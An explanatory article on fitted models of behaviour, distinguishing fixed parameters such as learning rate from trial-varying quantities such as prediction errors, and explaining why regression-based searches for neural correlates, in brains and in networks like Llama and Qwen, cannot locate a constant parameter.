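# Fixed behavioural parameters and trial-varying latent variables in the search for neural correlates

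## Parameters and trial variables in a fitted model of behaviour

Neuroscientists and psychologists often use a small mathematical model to describe the behaviour of a person or an animal. The model takes the agent's past experience and gives a probability for each choice the agent might make next. Researchers adjust the model to match these probabilities as closely as possible to the agent's actual choices. They then record brain activity and look for neural correlates, meaning activity that follows a quantity in the model. Researchers now apply the same procedure to artificial neural networks, where they can record every unit rather than a small sample.

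A fitted model of behaviour contains parameters and trial variables. A parameter stays constant over the trials to which researchers fit the model, such as how fast the agent learns or how much it dislikes risk. A trial variable is a latent (not directly observed) quantity that the fitted model computes anew on each trial, such as what the agent expects from an option or how far the last outcome fell short of that expectation. The difference determines which experiments can find a quantity's neural correlate. Researchers usually look for activity that rises and falls with a quantity in the model, and this method cannot find the correlate of a parameter, because the parameter does not vary across the trials.

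### Learning from reward

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use this "bandit" task to introduce the standard model, which has a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. The learning rule comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972:

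δ(t) = r(t) − V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + αδ(t)

Here r(t) is the outcome on trial t, say 1 for a win and 0 for nothing. V is the value of the chosen machine, the model's current estimate of the reward it will bring. The prediction error δ is the outcome minus this value. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error that the rule adds to the value. With α = 0 the agent never learns, and with α = 1 each new outcome replaces the old value. In the simple version of the model, the value of the unchosen machine does not change.

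The choice rule, softmax, turns values into probabilities:

P(choose k) = exp(βV_k) / Σ_j exp(βV_j)

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly differences in value determine choice. If the two machines have values of 0.7 and 0.5, an agent with β = 1 picks the better one 55% of the time and an agent with β = 10 picks it 88% of the time. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random.

α and β are parameters, and V, δ and the choice probability are trial variables. For example, two learners, one with α = 0.05 and one with α = 0.5, play the same machine five times and receive the same outcomes: win, win, nothing, win, win. Both start with a value of 0.5. *Using reinforcement learning models in social neuroscience* (Zhang, Lengersdorff and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb for this choice, which is that starting values should lie between the two possible outcomes.

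| Trial | r | α (slow learner) | V (slow) | δ (slow) | α (fast learner) | V (fast) | δ (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.549 | −0.549 | 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.521 | 0.479 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.281 |

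On trial 3, for instance, the fast learner expects 0.875 and gets nothing. Its error is −0.875, and it adds half of that to its value, which falls to about 0.438. The slow learner's error on the same trial is −0.549, but its value changes by only a twentieth of that. After the fifth trial, the fast learner's value is 0.859 and the slow learner's is 0.568.

For each learner, V and δ change from row to row, while α stays the same. The two learners differ in α, but they also differ in V and δ on every trial after the first, because α affects both. Over these five trials, V ranges from 0.438 to 0.875 for the fast learner but only from 0.500 to 0.549 for the slow learner.

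### What fitting returns

A researcher normally has only the choices and outcomes and must infer the parameters from them. Suppose that in the same five trials the agent always chose the same machine, the other machine kept a value of 0.5, and β is 5. For any candidate α, the researcher can run the model through the trials and calculate the probability of each choice the agent made. With α = 0.05 these probabilities are 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.56. With α = 0.5 they are 0.50, 0.78, 0.87, 0.42 and 0.75. The product of the first set is 0.044 and that of the second is 0.107, so the whole series is about two and a half times as probable under the higher learning rate.

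Maximum likelihood fitting carries this comparison through to the end. It searches for the combination of parameters that makes the observed series most probable. In practice, as Wilson and Collins explain, the computer adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, since a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for it to represent:

log-likelihood = Σ_t log P(choice on trial t, given everything before it and α, β)

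The same α and β appear in every term of this sum, so the search can return only one pair of values, chosen for how well it fits all the trials together.

The researcher calculates V and δ instead of searching for them. Once α and the starting value are settled, the learning rule and the actual outcomes determine every later value and every error, as in the table. A session of 200 trials therefore gives one α and one β, but 200 prediction errors and a value for each machine on each trial. Wilson and Collins list "parameter estimation" and "latent variable inference" as separate uses of a model. Latent variable inference still depends on parameter estimation, because a wrong estimate of α makes the whole series of V and δ wrong.

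Trial 4 shows how a series of choices can separate α from β. After the missed reward, the fast learner values the machine at 0.438, below the alternative, while the slow learner still values it at 0.521, above the alternative. β scales the difference in value but cannot change its sign, so no setting of β gives the slow learner the fast learner's preference. A tendency to switch after one missed reward is therefore evidence about α. If a task has few trials like this, a high α with a low β can produce much the same choices as a low α with a high β, so the two parameters are poorly identified.

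### Choosing between a gamble and a sure amount

The second model concerns risk and involves no learning. It gives each sum of money x a utility

u(x) = x^ρ

and values a gamble at its expected utility, the utility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The parameter ρ summarises risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble of equal or higher expected value. The lower ρ is below 1, the stronger that preference.

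Suppose an agent can choose between a 50% chance of 100 (and otherwise nothing) and a sure 40. With ρ = 1, utility equals the amount of money, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the agent prefers it to the sure 40. With ρ = 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, while the sure 40 has a utility of √40 ≈ 6.3, so the agent takes the 40. This agent would prefer any sure amount above 25 to the gamble, since √25 = 5.

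The expected utilities are the trial variables here. They change whenever the experimenter changes the offer, while ρ stays fixed. This model is simpler than the bandit one because the expected utilities do not depend on earlier trials, so two trials with the same offer have the same expected utilities, however far apart they come in the session.

One choice says rather little about ρ. The two options above are equally good at ρ ≈ 0.76, so an agent that takes the sure 40, and makes no mistakes, has a ρ somewhere below that. If it then prefers the gamble to a sure 30, its ρ must lie above 0.58, and further offers can narrow the range. For agents that do make mistakes, researchers usually feed the utilities into a softmax, and the fit again runs over the whole series. (The β of this softmax is awkward to compare between agents. The gap between the two options in the example is 1.3 units of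 utility at ρ = 0.5 and 10 units at ρ = 1, so the same β makes the second agent far more consistent.)

A closely related model, of patience, shows most clearly how poorly a single trial serves to estimate a parameter. It gives a reward x that arrives after d days a utility of x/(1 + κd), where the discount rate κ lies between 0 and 1. If an agent can have 20 now or 50 in 20 days, the options are equal at κ = 0.075. If the agent takes the 20 and the researcher fits only that choice, the best estimate is κ = 1, the greatest impatience the model allows. If the agent waits, the best estimate is κ = 0. *Leave-One-Trial-Out, LOTO*, a paper on estimating how parameters fluctuate from trial to trial, derives this result and shows that estimates become sensible only once the agent has chosen each option at least once.

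### The same quantity in other models

Whether a quantity is a parameter or a trial variable depends on the model. The Rescorla-Wagner model uses a single learning rate for all trials, but Zhang and colleagues point out that other models let the learning rate change over the experiment.

The Kalman filter, a method for tracking something that drifts and that the observer sees only through noise, is the best-known case. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, sets it beside the Rescorla-Wagner rule: a "Kalman gain" k(t) takes the place of α and grows with the learner's uncertainty. For a single option, in the form that Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, give, the equations are

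k(t) = (w(t−1) + v) / (w(t−1) + v + σ²)

w(t) = (1 − k(t)) × (w(t−1) + v)

where w is the learner's uncertainty about the value, v is how much the true value drifts from one trial to the next, and σ² is how noisy the outcomes are. Start with w = 1, v = 0.1 and σ² = 1, and the gain over the first five trials is 0.52, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.29, on its way to a floor of 0.27. The learner takes large steps while it knows little and smaller ones later. The outcomes do not enter these two equations, so the gain depends only on the trial number. A researcher may look for its correlate, but will have trouble telling it apart from anything else that declines over a session, such as alertness.

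Volatility is how often or how fast the reward probabilities in a task change, and the drift v represents it in the filter. It is easy to confuse with noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, distinguish the two and stress that the learning rate depends on both. Raising σ² tenfold in the example while holding v fixed makes the gain settle near 0.10 instead of 0.27. The gain is lower because a large error in a noisy task may well be chance, whereas in a volatile task it suggests that the reward probabilities have changed.

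In the ordinary Kalman filter, the volatility v is a fixed parameter that the learner knows. In the volatile Kalman filter of Piray and Daw's 2020 paper, volatility is instead a trial variable, which the learner estimates and updates on every trial using an error-correcting rule much like the one for value. This model adds a constant, λ, which sets how fast the volatility estimate changes. When λ = 0, the model reduces to the ordinary filter.

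Pearce-Hall models take another route to a changing learning rate, through surprise. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, proposed that the readiness to learn about a signal, its "associability", equals the absolute size of the prediction error on the trial before. An animal stops learning about a signal whose consequences it predicts well and starts again when something unexpected follows. Later researchers combined this idea with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The hybrid in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* is typical:

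V(t+1) = V(t) + κα(t)δ(t)

α(t+1) = η|δ(t)| + (1 − η)α(t)

Here κ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the discount rate. With κ = 1, η = 0.5 and a starting α of 0.5, the hybrid model gives learning rates of 0.50, 0.50, 0.38, 0.63 and 0.54 for the five outcomes in the table. The learning rate falls as the wins become expected and rises after the missed reward on trial 3. Because α(t) varies from trial to trial, as V and δ do, it is legitimate to search for its trial-by-trial correlate. The constants are now κ and η, and such a search cannot find their correlates.

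Some evidence suggests that learning rates do vary, as these more elaborate models assume. Pearce and Hall describe an experiment in which rats first learned that a tone or a light signalled a moderate shock, and then received a stronger shock after the tone. The rats trained on the tone were slower to learn about the stronger shock than those trained on the light, even though they had already learned that the tone signalled shock. Two presentations of the tone without shock, given just before the test, removed this disadvantage. A fixed α does not explain this, and neither does the simple Kalman gain, which would not rise after two more presentations. A rule in which surprise drives the learning rate predicts it. In people, Piray and Daw cite imaging work in which activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, covaried with the learning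 rate that was optimal for the task.

Choices alone may not show whether a learning rate is fixed or changes by trial. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, from September 2025, compared Rescorla-Wagner with several models whose learning rate changes by trial, including a Pearce-Hall hybrid. When people learned about uncertain rewards of varying size, the models could not be reliably distinguished by their performance. The Pearce-Hall hybrid also gave much higher learning rates than the other models with changing rates. Two teams could therefore fit the same choices about equally well, but one would have a series of learning rates to correlate with brain activity and the other would have a single learning rate.

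Researchers can also let a parameter vary across trials without writing a new model. The Leave-One-Trial-Out method fits the model to all the trials, then fits it again with one trial left out. The difference between the two estimates is a sign of whether the parameter was above or below its average on the omitted trial. This measure is rough and relative, and it assumes that the parameter fluctuates, which the researcher has to test separately.

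### A summary, and perhaps not a part

It is tempting to read a fitted α as the setting of a dial somewhere in the agent. The mathematics does not require one. By substituting the learning rule into itself, Zhang and colleagues rewrite value as a weighted sum of past outcomes, in which the latest outcome has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. For the fast learner in the table the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125; for the slow one they are 0.05, 0.048, 0.045, and 77% of its value after five trials is still the 0.5 it began with. An agent that kept a fading record of outcomes and added them up would make exactly the same choices as one that multiplied each error by α. In the first agent α describes how quickly the record fades, and no component need hold the number. (In an artificial network the fitted α is also a different thing from the optimiser step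 size, the number that scales each change to the network's weights during training.)

A model with a fixed parameter can fit behaviour well even if the underlying quantity changes from trial to trial. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, simulated learners whose learning rate rose after surprising errors, then fitted them with a model that had one fixed learning rate, α. The model clearly beat random choice, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but its estimates were wrong. More adaptive learners had lower typical learning rates but higher fitted values of α. The fit also underestimated β, which made flexible learning look like random exploration. A fully adaptive model fitted to learners with a fixed rate also made them look more random than they were. Nassar and Gold recommend measuring the learning rate directly where possible. If people state a numerical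 prediction on every trial, the learning rate for that trial is the change in the prediction divided by the error, and no fitting is needed.

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) found that fitted parameter values differed more between tasks than between people within a task. The 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, did three learning tasks in one session. Their mean learning rate for positive outcomes was 0.07 in a task where every correct answer was rewarded, 0.22 in one where correct answers were rewarded 70% of the time, and 0.77 in one where the correct box kept switching sides. Fitting noise does not explain these differences, because the same procedure gave similar values across tasks for simulated agents whose parameters were the same in all three. Some of the difference may come from the models, since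 each task had its own best-fitting model and the one for the first task attributed part of the learning to working memory. People with high learning rates in the 70% task also tended to have high ones in each of the other two tasks. But learning rates in those other two tasks were not correlated with each other, which is hard to reconcile with each person having a stable learning rate across tasks.

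## How a search for neural correlates works, and why a constant drops out

After fitting a model, a researcher searches for neural correlates mostly by linear regression, comparing the model's series of values or prediction errors with the activity of each unit. A unit is any element the researcher tests, such as a neuron, a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan) or a hidden unit in an artificial network.

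### The procedure step by step

The researcher first fits several models to the agent's choices. Wilson and Collins advise using only the model that best explains behaviour in the next step, because someone who compares latent variables from many models with brain activity will eventually find one that correlates.

The researcher then calculates V and δ for every trial from the fitted parameters and the agent's actual choices and outcomes. Choices simulated by the model would soon differ from the agent's, and prediction errors calculated from them would reflect a history the agent never had.

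Next comes a regression for each unit:

y(t) = b + φδ(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the unit's activity on trial t, b is its baseline (the "intercept") and ε(t) is the activity the other terms leave unexplained. The coupling coefficient φ is the change in activity when δ rises by 1. A unit unrelated to δ should have a φ near zero, so the researcher divides the estimate of φ by its standard error and checks whether the ratio is larger than chance would usually produce.

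The fast learner in the slot-machine example (α = 0.5) had prediction errors of 0.500, 0.250, −0.875, 0.562 and 0.281. Suppose a neuron fires 12, 11, 6, 13 and 11 times just after the five outcomes. The regression gives b = 9.9 and φ = 4.6 (standard error 0.3). The neuron fires about ten spikes when the outcome is as expected, and 4.6 more spikes for each unit of prediction error.

The neuron may still encode something similar to δ rather than δ itself. Most of the variation in δ comes from the one missed reward, and the neuron's activity correlates with the outcome r alone at 0.95, compared with 0.99 for δ. A common remedy is to enter r and V as separate terms. Since δ = r − V, a unit that encodes prediction error should fire more when r is high and less when V is high.

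The result does not confirm the fitted learning rate either. The slow learner's prediction errors, calculated with α = 0.05, correlate at 0.96 with the same activity. A strong correlate of δ therefore provides little evidence about the value of α, even though the researcher needed α to calculate δ.

*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* applies this kind of analysis to two macaques. The monkeys made a first choice that usually led to one state and occasionally to another, and the researchers recorded neurons in two prefrontal and two striatal regions. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate encoded the option values calculated by a model that accounts for where each first choice tends to lead. In the caudate, these values flipped when a rare transition occurred.

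### Prediction errors in Llama

The same steps work on a trained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) searched for prediction errors in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B while it played a text game. In each round, Llama chose left or right to reach an "apple" or "orange" state, which earned no points, and then chose left or right again for points. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first 7 rounds of each game. Its weights did not change, so anything it learned came from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

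Because the points come only after the second choice, the model of Llama's behaviour needs a prediction error that looks ahead, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, sets how much future reward counts. If an agent values going left at 4 and arrives in a state whose best option it values at 9, its error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91, even though it has not yet earned a point. The formula reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner error when γ = 0. The forward-looking model described Llama's choices better than the γ = 0 model (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better).

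Llama has 80 blocks of layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token of text, or 655,360 in all. If none of them were related to the prediction error, δ, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still give about 33,000 false positives. Partly to avoid this, Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each block, a small network that learns to rebuild the block's activity from a limited number of active features. They correlated these features with δ. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of its variance with δ. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices fitted the behavioural model less well.

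They found similar features in two other tasks. In one, Llama predicted the moves of simulated learners on a 5 × 5 grid. Some features had correlations of 0.75 or more with the learners' prediction errors, and removing four of these features made Llama's predictions considerably worse. The other task had no reward. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words, and the researchers calculated errors in predicting which words would follow. Correlations with these errors reached 0.60, and removing one feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible score was about 25%.

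The correlation of 0.58 is probably a little inflated. It is the highest of many, and the researchers averaged δ over the last four transitions partly because this matched Llama's activity well. Removing the features gives better evidence, but the control was weak because the researchers used the features least correlated with δ, which may do very little. They also trained new autoencoders for each task, so the study does not show whether the same feature represents prediction errors in all three.

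### Value and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both value and prediction error, mainly in models solving maths problems. They took V from the output of a probe, whereas in the standard procedure it comes from a model of behaviour. The probe was a small two-layer network trained to predict, from the activity in one layer of the language model, whether the model would reach the right answer. The prediction error is the change in V from one step to the next. At the end, it is the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the last V.

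Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs, and Xu and colleagues call the units that remain "value neurons". In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer to zero cut accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting a random 1% to zero changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

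A unit could matter this much because the rest of the network relies on it for many things, whether or not it encodes value. A later version of the paper tests this by zeroing other units known for large or influential activity. The largest resulting drop was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons in the same layer. This makes that explanation less likely, though Xu and colleagues still list large activations as a possible confound.

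The value signal is also fairly weak before the model begins its answer. Given one problem the model will solve and one it will fail, the probe scores the first higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking the problems by question length alone is right 62% of the time, and it did better than the probe for one of the four models. Some value neurons may therefore track a feature as simple as question length.

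The "dopamine neurons" are named after the brain cells whose firing follows reward prediction errors. One example is unit 1517 in layer 5 of a larger Qwen model. Its activity peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a mistake in one it had seemed likely to solve. Selected cases like these can make the relationship look stronger than it is. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between estimated prediction errors and those that a second probe read from the activity was 0.28. This average covers only errors above a cut-off, which the researchers chose from four because it gave the highest correlation. Still, when Xu and colleagues used the signal to pick the best of four candidate next steps, three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% for picking at random.

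### Why the regression cannot find α

Suppose the researcher who found φ = 4.6 now asks whether the same neuron also encodes α. The obvious move is to add α to the regression with a coefficient of its own, ψ:

y(t) = b + φδ(t) + ψα + ε(t)

But α is 0.5 on every trial, so ψα is a constant, just as b is, and the two merge:

y(t) = (b + 0.5ψ) + φδ(t) + ε(t)

The data determine only that b + 0.5ψ = 9.9. This holds if b = 9.9 and ψ = 0, in which case the neuron's activity does not depend on α, but also if b = 4.9 and ψ = 10, or if b = 19.9 and ψ = −20. All of these give the same predicted activity on every trial, so they fit equally well by any measure. In the regression, the column for α is a multiple of the column of ones for the intercept. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity and say that the data do not identify ψ.

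More trials do not help. To separate b from ψ, the regression has to invert a matrix, and after n trials the part of it that belongs to these two terms is

| | b | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| b | n | nα |
| ψ | nα | nα² |

The matrix has determinant n × nα² − (nα)² = 0 for any n, so it has no inverse. A million trials would determine the sum b + 0.5ψ to several decimal places, but ψ itself would be as undetermined as it is with five trials. A correlation fails too, because it divides by the standard deviation of each series, and the standard deviation of α is zero.

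Software does not always make the problem obvious. Some programs drop the extra column or give an error, but others return the solution with the smallest coefficients, which here is b = 7.95 and ψ = 3.98. This result looks like a finding but contains no information about α. If the researcher had entered the learning rate as 50 (per cent) instead of 0.5, these programs would have attributed nearly the whole baseline to the learning rate.

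Searching for units that encode αδ, the amount the learning rule adds to the value, does not get around this. On every trial αδ is exactly half of δ, so both have the same correlation with any unit. The size of the response cannot distinguish them either, because nobody knows in advance how many spikes a given neuron fires for an error of 1. Within a single condition, α does affect how quickly a value-coding unit's response to an old reward fades, but regressing activity on α cannot detect this.

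The two language-model studies did not look for a parameter and could not have found one. Demircan and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout the game and for every simulated learner on the grid. In the word task, they excluded features whose activity stayed constant from the correlation analysis.

### Three ways to vary the parameter

α can be told apart from the intercept once it takes at least two values in the data, because its column is then no longer a multiple of the column of ones. α can vary across conditions, agents or the contexts given to one network.

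To vary α between conditions, a researcher has one agent do two or more versions of a task that lead it to learn at different speeds, for instance one with stable reward probabilities and one where they often change. The researcher fits α separately in each version. Because the agent and its units stay the same, the researcher can test whether each unit's activity changes when the agent's learning rate does. But the task must also change between conditions, and a unit may respond to that change (more frequent shifts in reward probabilities, for example) rather than to α.

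Researchers can compare agents that learn the same task at different speeds. Wilson and Collins describe the same use of fitted parameters with non-neural measures, where researchers correlate the parameters with age or symptom scores, or compare them between patients and controls. The aim of comparing agents is to find what distinguishes fast learners from slow ones. A unit's activity could differ between fast and slow learners without ever changing within any one agent.

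Comparing agents also requires knowing which unit in one corresponds to which unit in another. For people, researchers usually compare brain regions. Two networks trained from different random starting weights generally have no such correspondence between individual units, but networks that share a base model may have one. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in a Qwen base model with those in two versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The base model shared roughly 44% of these neurons with each version, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

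A single network with frozen weights can also act as if it had different parameters after different contexts, such as a prompt to be cautious or a history of rapidly changing rewards. The researcher can present the same choices and outcomes after each context, which is impossible with an animal that remembers the first time. Comparing the network's activity across contexts can help show where it carries the information that sets its behaviour, but cannot locate anything that training has fixed in the weights and that no context alters. A unit may also respond to the wording of a prompt instead of the parameter.

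The grid task comes close to this design. Each prompt gave Llama the moves of one of 50 simulated learners. If each learner had used a different learning rate, the same recordings could have shown whether Llama represents the learning rate of the agent whose moves it predicts.

Preprocessing can remove this variation again. Before looking for dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues rescaled each unit's activity within each response by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This suits a search for prediction errors, which change from step to step, but a unit that stays at one level throughout a response becomes zero, whatever that level was. If a network encoded its degree of caution as a steady level of activity, high after one prompt and low after another, this rescaling would erase the difference.

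### Counting settings instead of trials

Each trial brings a new value of δ and so adds information to a search for δ, whereas all the trials in one setting repeat the same α. The sample size for a parameter is therefore the number of distinct parameter settings, not the number of trials. Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders for the game on 18,000 recordings of Llama's activity, which is a large sample in a search for δ but a sample of one in a search for α.

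The reason is that a unit's baseline differs between settings for many reasons besides α, such as alertness, a slight movement of the electrode or the wording of a prompt. Let σ_u be the typical size of these differences, σ the noise on a single trial and T the number of trials in each setting. If the prediction errors are similar in all settings, the variance of the estimate of ψ is

Var(ψ) = (σ_u² + σ²/T) / Σ(α_s − ᾱ)²

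where α_s is the learning rate in setting s, ᾱ is the average learning rate and the sum runs over the settings. More trials shrink only σ²/T. With σ_u = 1 and σ = 4 spikes, the top of the fraction is 1.16 with 100 trials per setting and 1.0016 with 10,000. A hundred times as much data reduces the variance by only 14%, while going from 8 settings to 16, with the same spread of learning rates, halves it.

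An analysis that treats every trial as a separate observation of α in effect assumes that σ_u is zero. With two settings of 500 trials each and the same noise, its standard error is nearly six times too small. Two settings also give no way to estimate σ_u from their averages, since a straight line always passes through two points. α fits the difference between the averages perfectly, but so does anything else that differs between the settings. Returning to an earlier setting in a new block helps to average out some of these other differences, although it is difficult to judge significance from a handful of blocks. Paraphrasing a prompt can similarly average out the effect of wording, but twenty versions of an instruction to be cautious still count as one setting if they all produce the same risk aversion.

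## An agent's fitted learning rate and its optimiser's step size

Two different numbers go by the name "learning rate" in work on trained networks. One is α, which a researcher estimates from the network's choices. The other is the optimiser step size, which a programmer sets before training. The optimiser is the program that trains the network, and it changes the network's weights θ by

θ ← θ − η × gradient

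Here the gradient is the direction in weight space in which the training loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. This η is unrelated to the constant in the Pearce-Hall hybrid. The step size is a setting of the training program, and the finished network need not contain any record of it. The fitted learning rate, α, describes how the finished network behaves.

### Learning with frozen weights

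An agent's fitted learning rate and its optimiser's step size are most clearly distinct in meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network trains on many tasks until it can learn a new one through changes in its activity, without any change to its weights. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network with 48 LSTM (long short-term memory) units on two-machine bandits like the one described earlier. Each unit holds a number that it copies from one step to the next unless its gates change it.

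On each trial the network received its last action, the last reward and the trial number, and produced a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The training method, advantage actor-critic, compares this estimate with the reward that follows. The optimiser then changes the weights to correct the estimate and to make the action more likely if the reward was higher than estimated, or less likely if it was lower. Training therefore has its own prediction error, which changes the weights by an amount that depends on the step size η.

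The network played 20,000 training episodes of 100 trials each. Every episode had new reward probabilities and began with the network's memory reset. Wang and colleagues then set the step size to zero, which froze the weights, and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It still found the better machine in each new bandit. It lost less reward while doing so than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the optimal method. With the weights frozen, a reward could affect later choices only through the network's input, and performance fell to chance when they withheld the reward from that input.

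### Fitting α to a frozen network

In another experiment, the reward probabilities changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network could infer which kind of episode it was in only from its rewards. Wang and colleagues joined the test episodes into blocks of ten low-volatility or ten high-volatility episodes and fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to each block. Models with a separate α for each block described the choices better than models with a fixed α of 0.5, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The fitted α was higher in the high-volatility blocks.

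As a control, they ran the same analysis on a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner whose true α was 0.5. Separate learning rates gave no benefit, and the fits recovered the true value, so the fitting method is unlikely to have caused the difference between blocks. But the network is not exactly a Rescorla-Wagner learner. Its fits improved when the model included a lapse rate, which allows for some choices unrelated to value, while the control learner's fits did not. Each block's α is also an average over episodes in which the network first had to estimate how volatile the task was, so the network's learning rate probably changed within each episode.

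Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, examined these changes more closely using a task on which Behrens and colleagues had found that people learned faster in volatile periods. In each test episode, the reward probabilities stayed the same for 100 trials and switched every 25 trials for another 100, in either order. The researchers fitted α within a ten-trial window that moved forward one trial at a time, pooling the trials in each window across all episodes with the same order. The network's fitted learning rate, like people's, was higher in the volatile half.

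The step size (η) was 0.00005 during training, and Wang and colleagues stress that the fitted learning rates (α) were orders of magnitude larger. Even an α of 0.05 would be a thousand times the step size. This difference in size is weaker evidence than it looks, because α multiplies an error in reward to give a change in value, while η multiplies a gradient to give a change in a weight. A small η can produce a large α if many weights change together. The stronger evidence is that α was well above zero when the step size was zero, and that one set of frozen weights gave different values of α in stable and volatile periods.

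### What the volatility units track

Because α takes more than one value in this network, one can search for units that follow it. Wang and colleagues searched instead for units that follow the true volatility. In each episode they regressed each unit's activity on volatility (coded 0 for the stable half and 1 for the volatile half), the previous reward, the next action and the current reward probability. On average, 37% of the units (standard error 1%), or about 18 of the 48, had a significant slope for volatility after a correction for the number of units.

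A unit that drifted over the 200 trials would also pass this test, since volatility changes only once per episode. A second analysis largely addresses this problem by comparing different episodes at the same trial number, when some were in their stable half and others in their volatile half. Units began to distinguish the two kinds of episode shortly after trial 25. The first switch in episodes that begin with the volatile half occurs then, and before it the network has almost no evidence to tell the two kinds apart.

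These units carry information about volatility, but that does not mean they encode the learning rate. Volatility is a property of the task, and the network's estimate of it, if it has one, is a trial variable. In this task α rises with volatility, so a unit that tracked either one would correlate with both. A unit that tracked how often recent outcomes had been surprising might also correlate with both, and the regression did not include recent surprise.

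The team also intervened on the two units with the strongest positive correlation with volatility, lowering their activity by a fixed amount from the start of the volatile period. The fitted learning rate fell. This is better evidence than a correlation that the units affect learning, but it does not establish what they encode, because lowering an estimate of volatility should slow learning just as lowering a learning rate would. Changing other units by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to these two.

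Changing the noise in the outcomes would better distinguish a unit that encodes the learning rate from one that encodes volatility. In the Kalman filter example, a tenfold increase in noise lowered the learning rate from 0.27 to about 0.10 while volatility stayed the same. If the network can tell noise from volatility, only the unit that encodes the learning rate should track this fall.

The network may also have no learning rate to find. *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) argues that the activity of such networks is a belief about which task the network is in. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how a belief can produce different learning rates. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and an agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief that the left machine is the 80% one. It starts undecided,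 wins three times on the left and then gets nothing there. If the machines never swap payout rates, the reward it expects from the left falls from 0.791 to 0.765. If they swap with probability 0.2 after each trial, it falls from 0.650 to 0.475. Dividing each change by the prediction error gives a learning rate of 0.03 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, although the agent's calculations use only a belief and a swap probability.

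Alver and Precup tested their idea on a bandit in which one machine always paid and the other never did. They trained one agent in the usual way. They erased a second agent's memory after every choice but, from the second choice on, told it which task it was in. Both agents averaged about 9.5 rewards in ten choices, which suggests that the first agent's memory had been supplying the task's identity. The result shows that a belief about the task is enough for good performance in this bandit, where a single outcome reveals which machine pays. It gives little evidence about what else the activity might hold when an agent has to infer volatility over dozens of trials.

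### Telling the two numbers apart

Some simple manipulations distinguish learning through activity from learning through weight changes:

| Manipulation | Agent that learns by changing its weights | Agent that learns through its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Set the step size to zero and refit α | α falls to zero | α stays the same |
| Withhold the reward from the input at test | The agent still learns, because the optimiser uses the reward | Choices stop depending on reward |
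| Retrain with another step size to the same policy | α changes with the step size in use | α stays the same |

In the third test, the network must be retrained to the same policy because the step size affects how quickly training proceeds and sometimes which policy it reaches. A network trained too briefly may have a different α for that reason alone. The researcher should first check that the retrained network chooses in the same way as the original after the same histories.

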